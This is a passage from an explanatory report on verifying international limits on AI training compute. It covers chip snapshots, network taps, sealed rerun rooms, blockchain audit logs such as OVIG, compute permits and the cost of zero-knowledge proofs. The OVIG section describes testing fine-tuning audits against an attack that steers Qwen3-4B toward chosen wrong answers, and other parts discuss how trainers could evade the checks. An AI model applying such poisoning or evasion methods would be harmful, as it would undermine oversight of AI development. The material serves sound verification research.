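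A trainer with unlimited access to its own chips could disable the firmware, but most ways of doing so damage the chip visibly. Inspectors therefore examine a random sample of chips for tampering and read the saved hashes. Shavit's formula for the size of the sample is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose a trainer owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s and the limit is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Snapshots from before the limit prove nothing, so Shavit calculates the chance of catching a run that continues to twice the limit. At the chips' peak speed, the part over the limit would occupy about 3,800 of them for 30 days. A randomly chosen chip took part with a probability of 3.8%, and a chip that took part has at least one snapshot from that month with a probability of 95%. The chance that at least one of 63 inspected chips exposes the run is

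1 − (1 − 0.038 × 0.95)^63 ≈ 0.90

That comes to roughly 770 inspections a year. To catch a run of this size anywhere in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. This would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. But the number of inspections grows with the stock of chips, and the verifier needs a reliable register of who owns them.

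Shavit considered cryptographic methods, including proofs that a neural network computed its output correctly, but set them aside because they were too inefficient to scale to the largest training runs. Peigné and colleagues' protocol uses sampling partly to address this inefficiency. Shavit's scheme would require chipmakers to build in the security features and approve only firmware that takes the snapshots. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without those features. A chipmaker that colluded with the trainer could also leave a way to switch the snapshots off.

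### Six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, respond to such weaknesses by combining methods. Their working paper, from the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 18 experts. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others:

1. Security features in the AI chips sign a record of what each chip ran.
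2. Network taps copy data moving between chips or servers, and a separate computer checks that it fits the declared work.
3. Sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. The verifier reruns samples of the declared work and checks that the declarations account for the chips' total activity.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies look for violations by their own means.

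None of these layers depends on zero-knowledge proofs. Baker and colleagues propose protecting the trainer's secrets with secure hardware or a trusted cluster like Shavit's. In such a cluster, the verifier supplies and guards the machines, and the trainer controls what information leaves.

A network tap on the links between individual chips would give the most information about what the chips are doing, but those links carry terabytes per second, and installing taps there would mean redesigning proprietary hardware. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to reach, but they reveal less. A tap between servers would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to store a random sample or process the data as it arrived.

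The last three layers rely on many people working on each large model. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that the trainer regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier secures. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the trainer could not tell who had reported something. A state might still confine a violation to a small, loyal team, and the number of people needed will fall as AI takes over more of the work.

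Baker and colleagues conclude that the staff-based layers could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that can sign a statement of what code it is running. Baker and colleagues discuss it under its industry name, Confidential Computing. The trainer could supply its encrypted weights, and the verifier could supply an encrypted test. The chip would give both only to a program that the two sides had approved, then run the test and sign the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

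The verifier gets a signature from the chip instead of the proof that the previous section's protocol would provide. The signature is useful only if nobody else has the chip's private key and the chip has no hidden functions. The verifier therefore has to trust the companies that designed and made the chip, and has to believe that the trainer, which has physical possession of the chip, hasn't broken into it. Baker and colleagues find the security record of such hardware discouraging. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security certification, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

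In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya (2026) advises researchers to stop trying to build complex chips that two rival states could both trust. In one experiment, researchers hid a malicious function in a chip by changing only the dopants, the impurities that determine how silicon conducts. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control researchers have worked for three decades on electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

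### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, moves the checking from the AI chip to a second, simpler one. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes a version in which a "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors all instructions and data going in and out. It can count operations without double-counting. Some versions would also block work that breaks a rule. Baker and colleagues class FlexHEGs with network taps because they observe the AI chip from outside.

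The verifier no longer has to trust the AI chip, but it must trust the guarantee processor and the enclosure. The processor can use a public design for its core security functions, but anyone who defeats it can get around the whole check. Ansari found no published figures for how much the processor would slow the AI chip. Whoever controls a processor that can refuse work could also shut down a rival's data centre. Some proposals would require several parties to approve such a step.

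A cheaper option would be to use the counters for operations and data traffic that H100s already have. Ansari thinks they could help a national regulator that deals with cooperative cloud companies. They would be the weakest choice against a determined cheat, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware.

Ansari rates on-chip metering, which includes FlexHEGs, as "requires R&D", the third of four levels of readiness. This rating means the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. The total of five and a half to eight years is close to Peigné and colleagues' estimate for purpose-built chips. Ansari also counts cryptographic proof of training among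 the least mature methods.

The delay matters because hardware controls are easiest to introduce while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks this concentration may last only about as long as the development work.

### Taps and sealed rooms

Cankaya wants a system that states could install around existing chips within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The design treats a group of a few hundred AI chips as an island, with monitored cables as the only way in or out. It works as follows:

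1. A splitter copies the light in the cable and sends the copy to a tap that the verifier provides. The tap hashes the traffic in slices. It runs no software and cannot distinguish a user's question from a file download.
2. Only the hashes go to the verifier. Another splitter shows the trainer exactly what the tap sent, and the trainer recomputes the hashes to confirm that they contain nothing else.
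3. The trainer keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and a list of what each slice contains.
4. Later the verifier chooses some of the hashes and sends a challenge over a link that carries light in one direction only.
5. The trainer loads the matching traffic, the weights and the settings into a sealed room in its own data centre. At least three small groups of computers work there, one that the trainer trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. They rerun the computation and check it against the rules.
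6. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides see it. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The design is also called the "Glass Perimeter". The parts that both sides must trust are mainly optical components, such as splitters and one-way links, that contain no computing logic. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The only computers each side needs to trust are its own.

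A tap could still be used to smuggle out secrets in the timing or colour of its light pulses. The trainer therefore passes the signal through equipment that converts it to electricity and back to light, and changes its timing. The verifier also gets a copy of this output, to check that the trainer has not altered the hashes.

The computers in the sealed room need fast AI chips for the reruns, but the verifier may not trust any that are available. Cankaya proposes giving the fast chip the inputs but not the trainer's claimed result. A small device that the verifier does trust then compares the chip's result with the claimed one. A compromised chip can't copy the claimed result because it never receives it.

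As with spot checks on a dataset, the number of checks depends on how much cheating the verifier wants to rule out, not on how many chips the trainer owns. Three hundred clean checks give 95% confidence that less than 1% of the work was forbidden.

This design closely resembles that of Peigné and colleagues until the challenge, but their verifier never has a machine in contact with the weights. In Cankaya's sealed room, the verifier's computer works on the weights directly, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. The computer could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, since the missing verdict would be a signal. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. In return for this risk, the verifier can recheck old records with better software, or have an AI system read the model's outputs for signs of forbidden use.

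Cankaya calls the sealed room plan A and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs, plan B, if they mature and become the better choice. Unlike Shavit, Cankaya thinks sampling could already make the overhead of proofs tolerable for some checks on finished models. The open problem, which Peigné and colleagues also have to solve, is how to reproduce a GPU's exact rounding inside a proof.

### Where the sealed room falls short

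Cankaya's design is better suited to inference (running a finished model) than to training. A few hundred chips can run inference as a separate island with fairly light outside traffic. Training involves far more chips constantly exchanging data, so the island would have to contain the whole cluster, or the taps would have to sample the much faster internal links. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready.

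This limits what the system can do for compute thresholds. If reruns of declared inference account for everything a group of chips did, the verifier has good evidence that those chips weren't secretly training a model. That would help enforce a pause, but neither this evidence nor an audit of the finished model would show that a declared training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP.

Readers of the draft raised two further objections. One reader argued that exact reruns require every part of the software to behave identically each time, that an update to any part could break this, and that the burden would push serious work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that inference usually repeats exactly under fixed conditions, and that a rerun needs little more than the weights, chip type, software versions, batch size, and how the work was divided among chips. Cankaya had demonstrated this with Qwen3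 4B, a small language model. The reader accepted the point for inference but not for training.

The other objection was that an AI inspector judging how people use a model will sometimes flag innocent work. A trainer could hide violations among these false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore the warnings. Cankaya's draft says that the two sides must agree in advance on how to investigate an anomaly, but doesn't specify a procedure. False alarms are less of a problem for a rule with a numerical limit, because everyone who reruns the computation correctly gets the same answer.

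### The approaches compared

| Approach | What the verifier must trust | What the verifier learns | Hardware needed | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training (Peigné and colleagues) | The proof system and the network tap | Declared limits, hashes, running FLOP total, proof results | Network taps | About 36 months to a deployable proof of concept |
| Snapshots and transcripts (Shavit) | Chip firmware and the trusted cluster | Hashes and test results | Chips with secure firmware, and a small trusted cluster | Design only, with no secure test for transcripts yet |
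| Trusted execution environments | The chip's designer, its maker and its secret keys | The signed result of an approved program | Features in some current chips, and probably new chips for use between rivals | In pilot use, but probably breakable by a state |
| FlexHEGs | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | Operation counts or a verdict on compliance | New hardware around the AI chip | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
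| Taps and sealed rooms (Cankaya) | Its own computers, optical parts and physical security | Hashes and short verdicts | Taps, splitters and a small computer room | Working draft, for inference first |
| Power sensors with reruns (Baker and colleagues) | The sensors and the trusted cluster | Power readings and test results | Sensors and a small trusted cluster | Rough power monitoring possible now, full method unfinished |
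| Whistleblowers and interviews (Baker and colleagues) | That enough staff will talk, or lie badly | Answers to agreed questions | None | Could start soon, with uncertain reliability |

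## The case for putting proofs and permits on a public blockchain

Every method in the last two sections produces hashes that someone has to keep. A trainer who held the only copy could replace an old hash and claim nothing had changed. A verifier who held it could lose an entry that cleared the trainer, or say the entry had arrived too late. A company may trust its regulator to keep the hashes, but two rival states would each distrust a copy kept by the other.

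One proposal is to keep the log on a public blockchain, where no single party can backdate, alter or hide an entry from the others. A separate proposal would have a blockchain carry permits that AI chips would need to keep running, so that no government or company could quietly favour one user. The log can help to show what a trainer did, but only the permits can stop a chip, and they don't show what it computed.

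### Commit first, then choose the sample

Spot checks work only if the trainer commits to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Suppose a training run has 500 parts, the trainer cheated in 50 of them, and the verifier checks 25 at random. The chance of catching at least one bad part is about 93%. If the trainer learns in advance which 25 parts the verifier will check, it can do those parts honestly, and the chance falls to zero.

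In Peigné and colleagues' protocol, the verifier reveals its secret random number only after signing the trainer's last record. But the two sides may later disagree about which came first. A hostile verifier could refuse to sign, or claim that the record arrived after the number was public. If both sides have to post on a blockchain, the order of the blocks settles the dispute, and other countries can check it.

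A protocol can also use the hash of a future block as the random number that chooses the sample, since nobody knows that hash in advance. The verifier then has no secret that a spy or a bribed official could pass to the trainer. Whoever assembles a block has a little influence over its hash, so a public randomness beacon (a service that publishes unpredictable numbers on a schedule) may be a safer source.

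Only a small part of the log needs to go on the blockchain. A run like Llama 3 405B's, with 100,000 steps and 756 Merkle roots of 32 bytes each per step, would produce about 2.4 gigabytes of roots alone. But each link in the trainer's hash chain commits to all the earlier ones, so the trainer could store the roots elsewhere and post only the last link of each window.

### OVIG, a protocol that uses a blockchain

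*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete protocol of this kind, designed for a commercial problem in which a customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model. The customer wants to know that the company did the declared training, without skipping work or planting a hidden behaviour. The cloud company is the trainer, and the verifier is a committee with an odd number of members, most of whom have to be honest.

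| Stage | On the blockchain | Off the blockchain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Merkle roots of the starting model and dataset, training rules, random seeds, number of steps, permitted difference | The starting model and dataset, both public |
| After training | Merkle roots of the final model and of the saved states | The final model, saved weights and optimiser states |
| Audit | Commitments that fix the evidence, and a later block hash that can help choose the sample | The opened states, and the committee's replay |

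The trainer saves its state at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps. Each interval starts from the state saved at the end of the previous one, so the trainer can't supply a convenient starting point for each. After the trainer posts both final roots, the protocol hashes them together with the later block hash, and the result determines which intervals the committee checks. The trainer opens the saved states for those intervals, and each committee member reruns the training between them.

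The rerun rarely reproduces the trainer's claimed weights exactly. Shavit's scheme tolerates a small distance between the two sets of weights, but OVIG compares gradients. A committee member uses the same batch of data to compute one gradient from the rerun's weights and another from the claimed weights, then checks the differences against a limit for each percentile. This makes it harder to hide a large change to a few numbers behind a small average. Su and colleagues set the limits by running honest training on a range of chips and multiplying the differences they saw by three.

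OVIG caught every instance of four kinds of cheating in tests on four models, including Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. One kind was using only nine tenths of each declared batch. The researchers also tried an attack that pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers while staying within the limits. The attack succeeded every time against a distance test on the weights of Qwen3-4B when the intervals were 2,000 steps long, but it never succeeded against OVIG. Honest work occasionally failed OVIG's check, up to 1.1% of the time when limits from one dataset were reused on another.

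An audit puts little load on the blockchain. It used about 801,833 gas when measured on a test network for Base, a rollup built on Ethereum. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum and similar blockchains charge for work. A simple transfer of money uses 21,000 gas, according to Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Web 4.0*, so an audit uses about as much as 38 transfers. An audit's gas use barely changes with the number of saved states, because only their root goes on the chain.

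### Deposits as a deterrent

OVIG accepts a run unless a check fails, which is why its designers call it "optimistic". The trainer puts down a deposit at the start. If all the sampled intervals pass, it gets its payment and the deposit back. If one fails, it loses the payment and some or all of the deposit. The fewer intervals the committee checks, the larger the deposit has to be. Su and colleagues give these estimates for a fine-tuning run of a million steps, split into 500 intervals:

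| Share checked | Intervals replayed | Committee cost | Deposit needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5 | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 5% | 25 | $6.20 | $493 |
| 10% | 50 | $12.40 | $256 |
| 15% | 75 | $18.60 | $181 |

With 5% of the intervals checked, the whole procedure adds 14.3% to the computation.

These deposits are small because the customer's job is small and a cheating cloud company has little to gain. A trainer trying to get around a limit on frontier AI might have far more at stake. Suppose it cheats in a single interval and expects to gain $100 million from this. With 5% of intervals checked, it has a 95% chance of getting away with it. Su and colleagues' formula, with their allowance of 0.5% for false alarms, then requires the payment and the deposit together to exceed

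0.95 × $100 million ÷ (0.05 − 0.005) ≈ $2.1 billion

A company training its own model has no customer to pay it, so the deposit alone would have to be that large. Checking more intervals would reduce the deposit required. But the protocol relies on the trainer wanting to make money, and a state in a military race might accept losing its deposit.

A more basic problem with using OVIG for frontier training is that it gives the committee the weights and data. Su and colleagues leave privacy to later work. They also tested only fine-tuning, and most tests updated about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters. A treaty could most easily reuse OVIG's sequence of commitment, random choice and check. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the committee's replay, and a smart contract could then check them.

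### Many runs in one entry

Proofs are too large to post one by one on a public blockchain. If a treaty covered 1,000 training runs and each needed 300 step proofs of one megabyte, the blockchain would have to check and store 300 gigabytes of proofs. A rollup could compress them into a single short entry.

The following design applies the usual method of a rollup with validity proofs to Peigné and colleagues' step proofs. It is a reconstruction and does not follow a published plan for compute records.

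1. Before training, each trainer sends its commitment to the rollup's operator. The operator combines the new commitments under a Merkle root and posts the root. A commitment counts as made only when this root is on the blockchain, so the operator has to post often.
2. During training, each trainer sends in its step proofs. Each proof comes with a few public values, such as the run's number, the step, the running total of FLOP and the declared limit.
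3. The operator keeps a register with one line per run. It runs a public program that checks each proof and updates the matching line. For example, the line for run 417 might change from "step 10,000, total 3.8 × 10^24" to "step 20,000, total 7.6 × 10^24".
4. The operator then proves that it ran this program correctly. The new proof covers all 300,000 step proofs and shows that, together, they turn the old register into the new one.
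5. The operator posts the new proof, the register's old Merkle root and its new one. A smart contract confirms that the old root is the one it has stored, checks the proof, and stores the new root.
6. Anyone who wants to check run 417 asks for its line and the ten hashes that connect it to the root.

The entry in step 5 could be as short as 256 bytes: 64 for the two roots and 192 for the smallest kind of zkSNARK. Because the contract checks the proof, the operator cannot falsify an entry.

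However, the operator could still leave out a trainer's proofs, which would make it look as if the trainer had stopped cooperating. Rollups commonly deal with this by letting users whom the operator ignores submit directly to the contract at a higher price. The operator could also post a new root and withhold the register behind it. The register's lines are short, perhaps 100 bytes each, so the contract could require the operator to publish all 1,000 of them with every update. If the rules set a deadline for each proof, everyone could then see which trainers were late.

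The trusted setup that many zkSNARKs need is a drawback here too when the parties are rival states. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from the setup could forge an update to the register, even if the 300,000 underlying proofs were zkSTARKs. The states could instead post a zkSTARK, which is larger, and pay more for the space.

A contract could also accept weaker evidence than a zero-knowledge proof. Xia and colleagues list two other kinds that can accompany a blockchain transaction: claims with a challenge period, and signed statements from trusted execution environments. A register that mixed these kinds of evidence would need to label which one supports each entry. A blockchain could also serve as a worldwide register of who owns AI chips, and Ansari mentions a proposal to give the chips serial numbers on one for this purpose.

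### Chips that burn tokens

None of these records has any effect on a chip. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, suggested a direct connection in a June 2022 post on the LessWrong forum. His idea, "crypto-fed computation", is to build a lock into AI chips that makes them slow down or stop without a steady supply of cryptographic keys or tokens.

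In the simplest version, a group of chips has its own blockchain account, holding tokens called COMPUTE. To do a given number of operations, the chips must first "burn" some tokens by sending them to an address that nobody can spend from. An outside controller tops up the account, and the chips stop when it is empty.

Suppose one token permits 10^21 FLOP. A run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would burn 38,000 tokens. A regulator that wanted to stop a group of chips at 10^25 FLOP would put 10,000 tokens in the group's account. On a public blockchain, anyone could see tokens enter and leave the account, so one body could control the chips while another monitored them. Aguirre gives this as the reason for using a blockchain. The controller could also send the chips signed messages, but then only the controller would know how many it had sent.

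Aguirre was unsure how a chip could verify that its tokens had been spent. A chip receives data only through its owner's network, so the owner might intercept the payment, send back a fake confirmation and compute without spending tokens. One suggested remedy is a second device that checks the blockchain for the payment before releasing single-use keys to the chip. The owner might still request more keys than needed and save them for later.

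The post also lists practical obstacles. Locked chips would cost more to develop and probably to buy, customers would dislike outside control, and a handful of manufacturers would have to agree. Anyone who objected could use chips without locks. One reader warned that selling an "AI safety coin" would attract the scams common in cryptocurrency. Aguirre replied that the token's purpose was to provide a public count of the computation, and that trading it was not important to the idea.

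In *Keep the Future Human*, which argues for hard limits on AI computation, Aguirre (2025) later proposed a version with no tokens. The chapter *How to not build AGI* suggests that a "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, could license a fixed amount of training or inference at a time and turn a model off by withholding the next licence. A footnote adds that chips could require signed messages from several governors, such as any three out of five. This would share control without a blockchain, but it would lose the public count.

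### Three signatures a week

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants a different kind of permit. *d/acc* (Buterin, January 2025) considers what regulation would make sense if highly capable AI were very dangerous and perhaps five years away. The title refers to a philosophy of developing defensive technologies without concentrating power.

Buterin's first choice is to make AI users, and the companies that develop and offer AI, legally liable for the damage it causes. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical time, so people could prepare.

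Manufacturers would put a trusted security chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Any one of them could start a pause by withholding its signature, and ending the pause would require all three to sign.

The three bodies would sign the same message for everyone, perhaps only "week 23". Any chip could use the signed message, and any owner could pass it on. If the signatures named individual devices, the bodies could approve a military data centre and refuse a university.

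The one remaining way to cheat is for the three bodies to sign the message in secret and give it only to their favourites, while the rest of the world's chips stop. Buterin therefore suggests an optional rule that the hardware accept the message only with a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain, where everyone else can copy them. Permission for one device would then amount to permission for all of them. This is the strongest argument for a public blockchain in any of the permit schemes, because publication itself prevents the favouritism.

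Buterin thinks that armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and that governments usually exempt them from safety rules. An order to shut down data centres could include such exemptions, but a lock that treats all chips alike would make them difficult. He also prefers equal limits for everyone to a plan in which the United States wins an AI race and then imposes limits on China.

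Another reason is that rules based on training can go out of date. Buterin points to DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model with a reported training cost of only $6 million, and to OpenAI's o1, which shifted some of the cost from training to inference. A weekly permit applies to all work on the hardware, whether training or inference.

Buterin acknowledges that the liability rules and the pause "have holes in them" and could only be temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. He has since kept to the proposal. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. Basu (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* that Buterin preferred to build a "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90–99% if the risks grew, and wanted policy to treat very large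 data centres differently from small ones.

### Locks for the permits

Buterin's essay does not specify the hardware. The closest detailed design is the off-switch in Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). As Ansari describes it, each AI chip would contain thousands of security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Each block would control an essential part of the chip and check licences independently, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. The manufacturer would write the keys for checking signatures into permanent memory, and each block could generate its own random numbers.

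If the licensor has to sign one of those random numbers just after a block produces it, nobody can reuse last month's licence. But that licence works on only one chip, which allows the selective control that Buterin wants to avoid. If all chips receive the same message, the hardware needs another way to measure a week. It could count its own running time and then require the next message in the series, but an owner who left chips idle for ten weeks could then save up ten messages and use them during a pause.

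A weaker lock could arrive much sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) estimates that firmware updates could add licences with a FLOP quota to existing chips within a year. Tamper-proof limits would take several years.

### Permission and proof

A chip with a valid permit can run any workload. In Buterin's scheme, three signatures would let a data centre run its chips in week 23, and the blockchain would look the same whether they served a chatbot, forecast the weather or trained a model ten times over a legal limit. COMPUTE tokens would reveal more, but 38,000 burned tokens might represent one large training run, a hundred small ones or a few months of answering customers' questions. A regulator applying the EU threshold would still need to know which operations went into which model.

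*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a proposal in which each secure processor attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result it passes on, stating how much computation has gone into that result. By the end of training, the receipts would add up to the total computation used to train the model. That total could be recorded in a register like the one in the rollup example.

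A smart contract could also combine the two uses by releasing the next permit only to trainers whose latest proof was valid. A trainer that reached its declared limit would then lose the use of its chips without any official having to act. But these permits would have to differ between trainers, and Buterin's safeguard depends on everyone getting the same permit. Protection against favouritism would then depend on the contract's published rule and on whoever could change it.

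## Can training be proved at an affordable cost?

A register of proofs, or a permit that depends on them, is useful only if trainers can afford to make the proofs. Peigné and colleagues expect the proofs to add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run like Llama 3 405B's, while Baker and colleagues put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the original computation. These estimates are for different tasks, and neither comes from proving a large training run, which nobody has done.

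### From logistic regression to language models

In 2023, Garg and colleagues published one of the first practical proofs of training. It covered logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The same year, Haochen Sun and Hongyang Zhang presented a prover for neural networks in *zkDL*. On a GPU, it took less than a second to prove one training step on 64 examples for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each step on the image-recognition network VGG-11.

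Later systems dealt with language models. zkLLM (2024) proved inference, and VeriLoRA (2026) proved steps of fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also covers LoRA. The table gives times reported by each system's developers, most of them taken from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 review by Yihan Xia, Wenxin Xu and Taotao Wang.

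| System | What the proof covers | Parameters | Hardware | Proving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | One forward pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | One A100 (40 GB) | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 3–13 billion | One A100 (80 GB) | 122–249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | Not reported | Two to four 80 GB GPUs | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
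| Liang and colleagues | Main operations of a forward pass over 512 tokens | 1.1–13 billion | One A100 (40 GB) | 41–131 seconds |

Like the earlier provers for neural networks, zkLLM and VeriLoRA use fixed-point arithmetic, and Liang and colleagues generate proofs for a copy of the model with whole-number weights. The times come from different settings, so comparing them doesn't show which system is faster.

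VeriLoRA's developers, who include Taotao Wang, say that proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When Xia, Xu and Wang ran the software on a 7-billion-parameter model, they measured a ratio of 5,000 for texts of 64 tokens and 11,100 for texts of 2,048. The longer texts took 253 seconds to prove, which implies that the step itself took 23 milliseconds. But a LoRA step of that size needs about 5.7 × 10^13 operations, which would take an A100 about 180 milliseconds even at its peak speed, so the 23-millisecond baseline probably leaves out some of the work. With a 180-millisecond baseline, the ratio falls to about 1,400, which is close to the developers' figure.

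At 1,000 times the cost of training, a complete proof of a $100 million run would cost $100 billion. The multiple would probably be higher for pre-training, because LoRA lets the prover commit to the frozen weights once and reuse the commitment. VeriLoRA took 156 to 554 seconds to make that commitment, longer than it took to prove a step. In pre-training, every weight changes at every step, so the prover would have to commit to the whole model each time.

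Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by leaving the training steps out of the proof. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor chooses some texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. The proof takes the same amount of computation whether training took a thousand steps or a million. A regulator could use it to check a test score, but not compliance with a compute limit, because the score doesn't show how many operations produced the weights.

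### Backpropagation at a million parameters

*zkDL* gives a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward half of a training step, for a network with 10 million parameters, and VeriLoRA proves the backward half of a LoRA step for models with up to 13 billion. Peigné and colleagues write at one point that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with a million parameters or more, which is wrong if taken literally.

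Their narrower open problem, proving training for full language models in native floating-point arithmetic, remains unsolved. Both provers use fixed-point numbers, so their results don't show whether a zkVM can reproduce a GPU's rounding through a whole training step and get exactly the same gradient.

### Why proofs take so long

A zero-knowledge proof relies on equations over a finite field, called constraints, and cryptographers use the number of constraints to estimate roughly how much computation the proof requires. The numbers in these equations can be 256 bits wide, while AI chips get their speed from multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. One 256-bit multiplication takes many smaller integer operations, and until recently proving software did not use a GPU's matrix units.

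Functions such as the exponential are awkward to write as constraints, so provers usually look up their values in tables. These lookups accounted for 27% to 39% of VeriLoRA's proving time in Xia, Xu and Wang's measurements.

Memory is another problem. Ordinary software can discard intermediate results after using them, but a proof has to account for all of them, including the gradients in training. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total. The prover fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it handles one layer at a time. A 13-billion-parameter model with texts of 2,048 tokens was too large for a 40-gigabyte card and took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

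The prover also has to commit to all this data. With one common hash-based method, committing to 268 million numbers and proving a fact about them took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. Llama 3 405B has about 1,500 times as many weights, so doing the same for the model once would take about eight days at that rate.

Each of these problems is worse for training than for inference. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* says that the gradients, the optimiser's stored values and the random choice of data all add constraints. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training tolerates low-precision integers less well than inference and needs orders of magnitude more computation and memory.

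### Rounding and the matrix shortcut

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which fixed-point provers can check efficiently with sumcheck, an algebraic method whose computation grows with the size of the matrices instead of the number of multiplications. Freivalds' test, which compares A × (B × r) with C × r for a random vector r, reduces the work by a similar amount. For the attention multiplication in the compute-counter example, a full check would repeat about 5.5 × 10^11 multiplications, while Freivalds' test would need about 3.4 × 10^8, or 1,600 times fewer.

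A small example shows why rounding defeats the test. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and multiplies the row A = (1, 1) by a matrix B with rows (100, 0) and (0.4, 0.4). The exact product is (100.4, 0.4), which the chip correctly rounds to C = (100, 0.4). With r = (1, 1):

- C × r = 100.4, which rounds to 100.
- B × r = (100, 0.8), so A × (B × r) = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Rounding makes the test reject a correct product. If the verifier accepts small differences, a trainer could change the result by that much. In 2025, Bitan and colleagues published a version of sumcheck that tolerates limited errors. Peigné and colleagues think it could lead to a floating-point test, if someone finds an error limit tight enough to distinguish rounding from cheating.

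Another option is to convert every floating-point number exactly into a large whole number. These whole numbers would be too big for the zkVM's 31-bit field, and splitting them into pieces would make each operation take about 121 times as much computation. The exact product would also differ from the GPU's rounded one, so the trainer would still need to prove the rounding.

Without a shortcut, the zkVM has to repeat the arithmetic one multiplication at a time. Peigné and colleagues estimate that each paired multiplication and addition takes 90 constraints, and that each GPU can process a million constraints per second. That is about 11,000 multiplications a second, whereas an H100 running at 40% of its peak does about 200 trillion.

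At that speed, nobody could prove even one training step in full. With 405 billion weights and 2,048 tokens, the forward and backward passes take about 2.5 × 10^15 multiplications. At $2 per GPU-hour, the proof would cost about $120 million, more than the training run itself. Peigné and colleagues' constraint count for such a step is about 25 times the number of multiplications.

They therefore check a random sample of each product. In the attention example, the zkVM recomputes 4,605 of the 34 million entries. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 10^−20.

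### Proving everything and proving samples

The figure of 500,000 comes from a footnote in which Baker and colleagues roughly estimated the overhead for inference, although Peigné and colleagues cite it as an overhead for training. Baker and colleagues took zkLLM's 803 seconds as the time to prove one token. Ordinary software on the same type of GPU generated 668 tokens a second, and 803 × 668 is about 536,000. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* makes clear that the 803 seconds covered a pass over 2,048 tokens. That is 0.39 seconds per token, which reduces the ratio to about 260. This is probably too low, because software usually reads a prompt faster than it generates text. VeriLoRA's ratio of about 1,000 is a better guide to the overhead of proving every operation, since it at least includes a backward pass.

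Peigné and colleagues' 2% to 10% overhead comes mainly from preparing for spot checks, which requires making the arithmetic repeatable and hashing intermediate results during training. The proofs add further overhead, which depends on how many the verifier requests.

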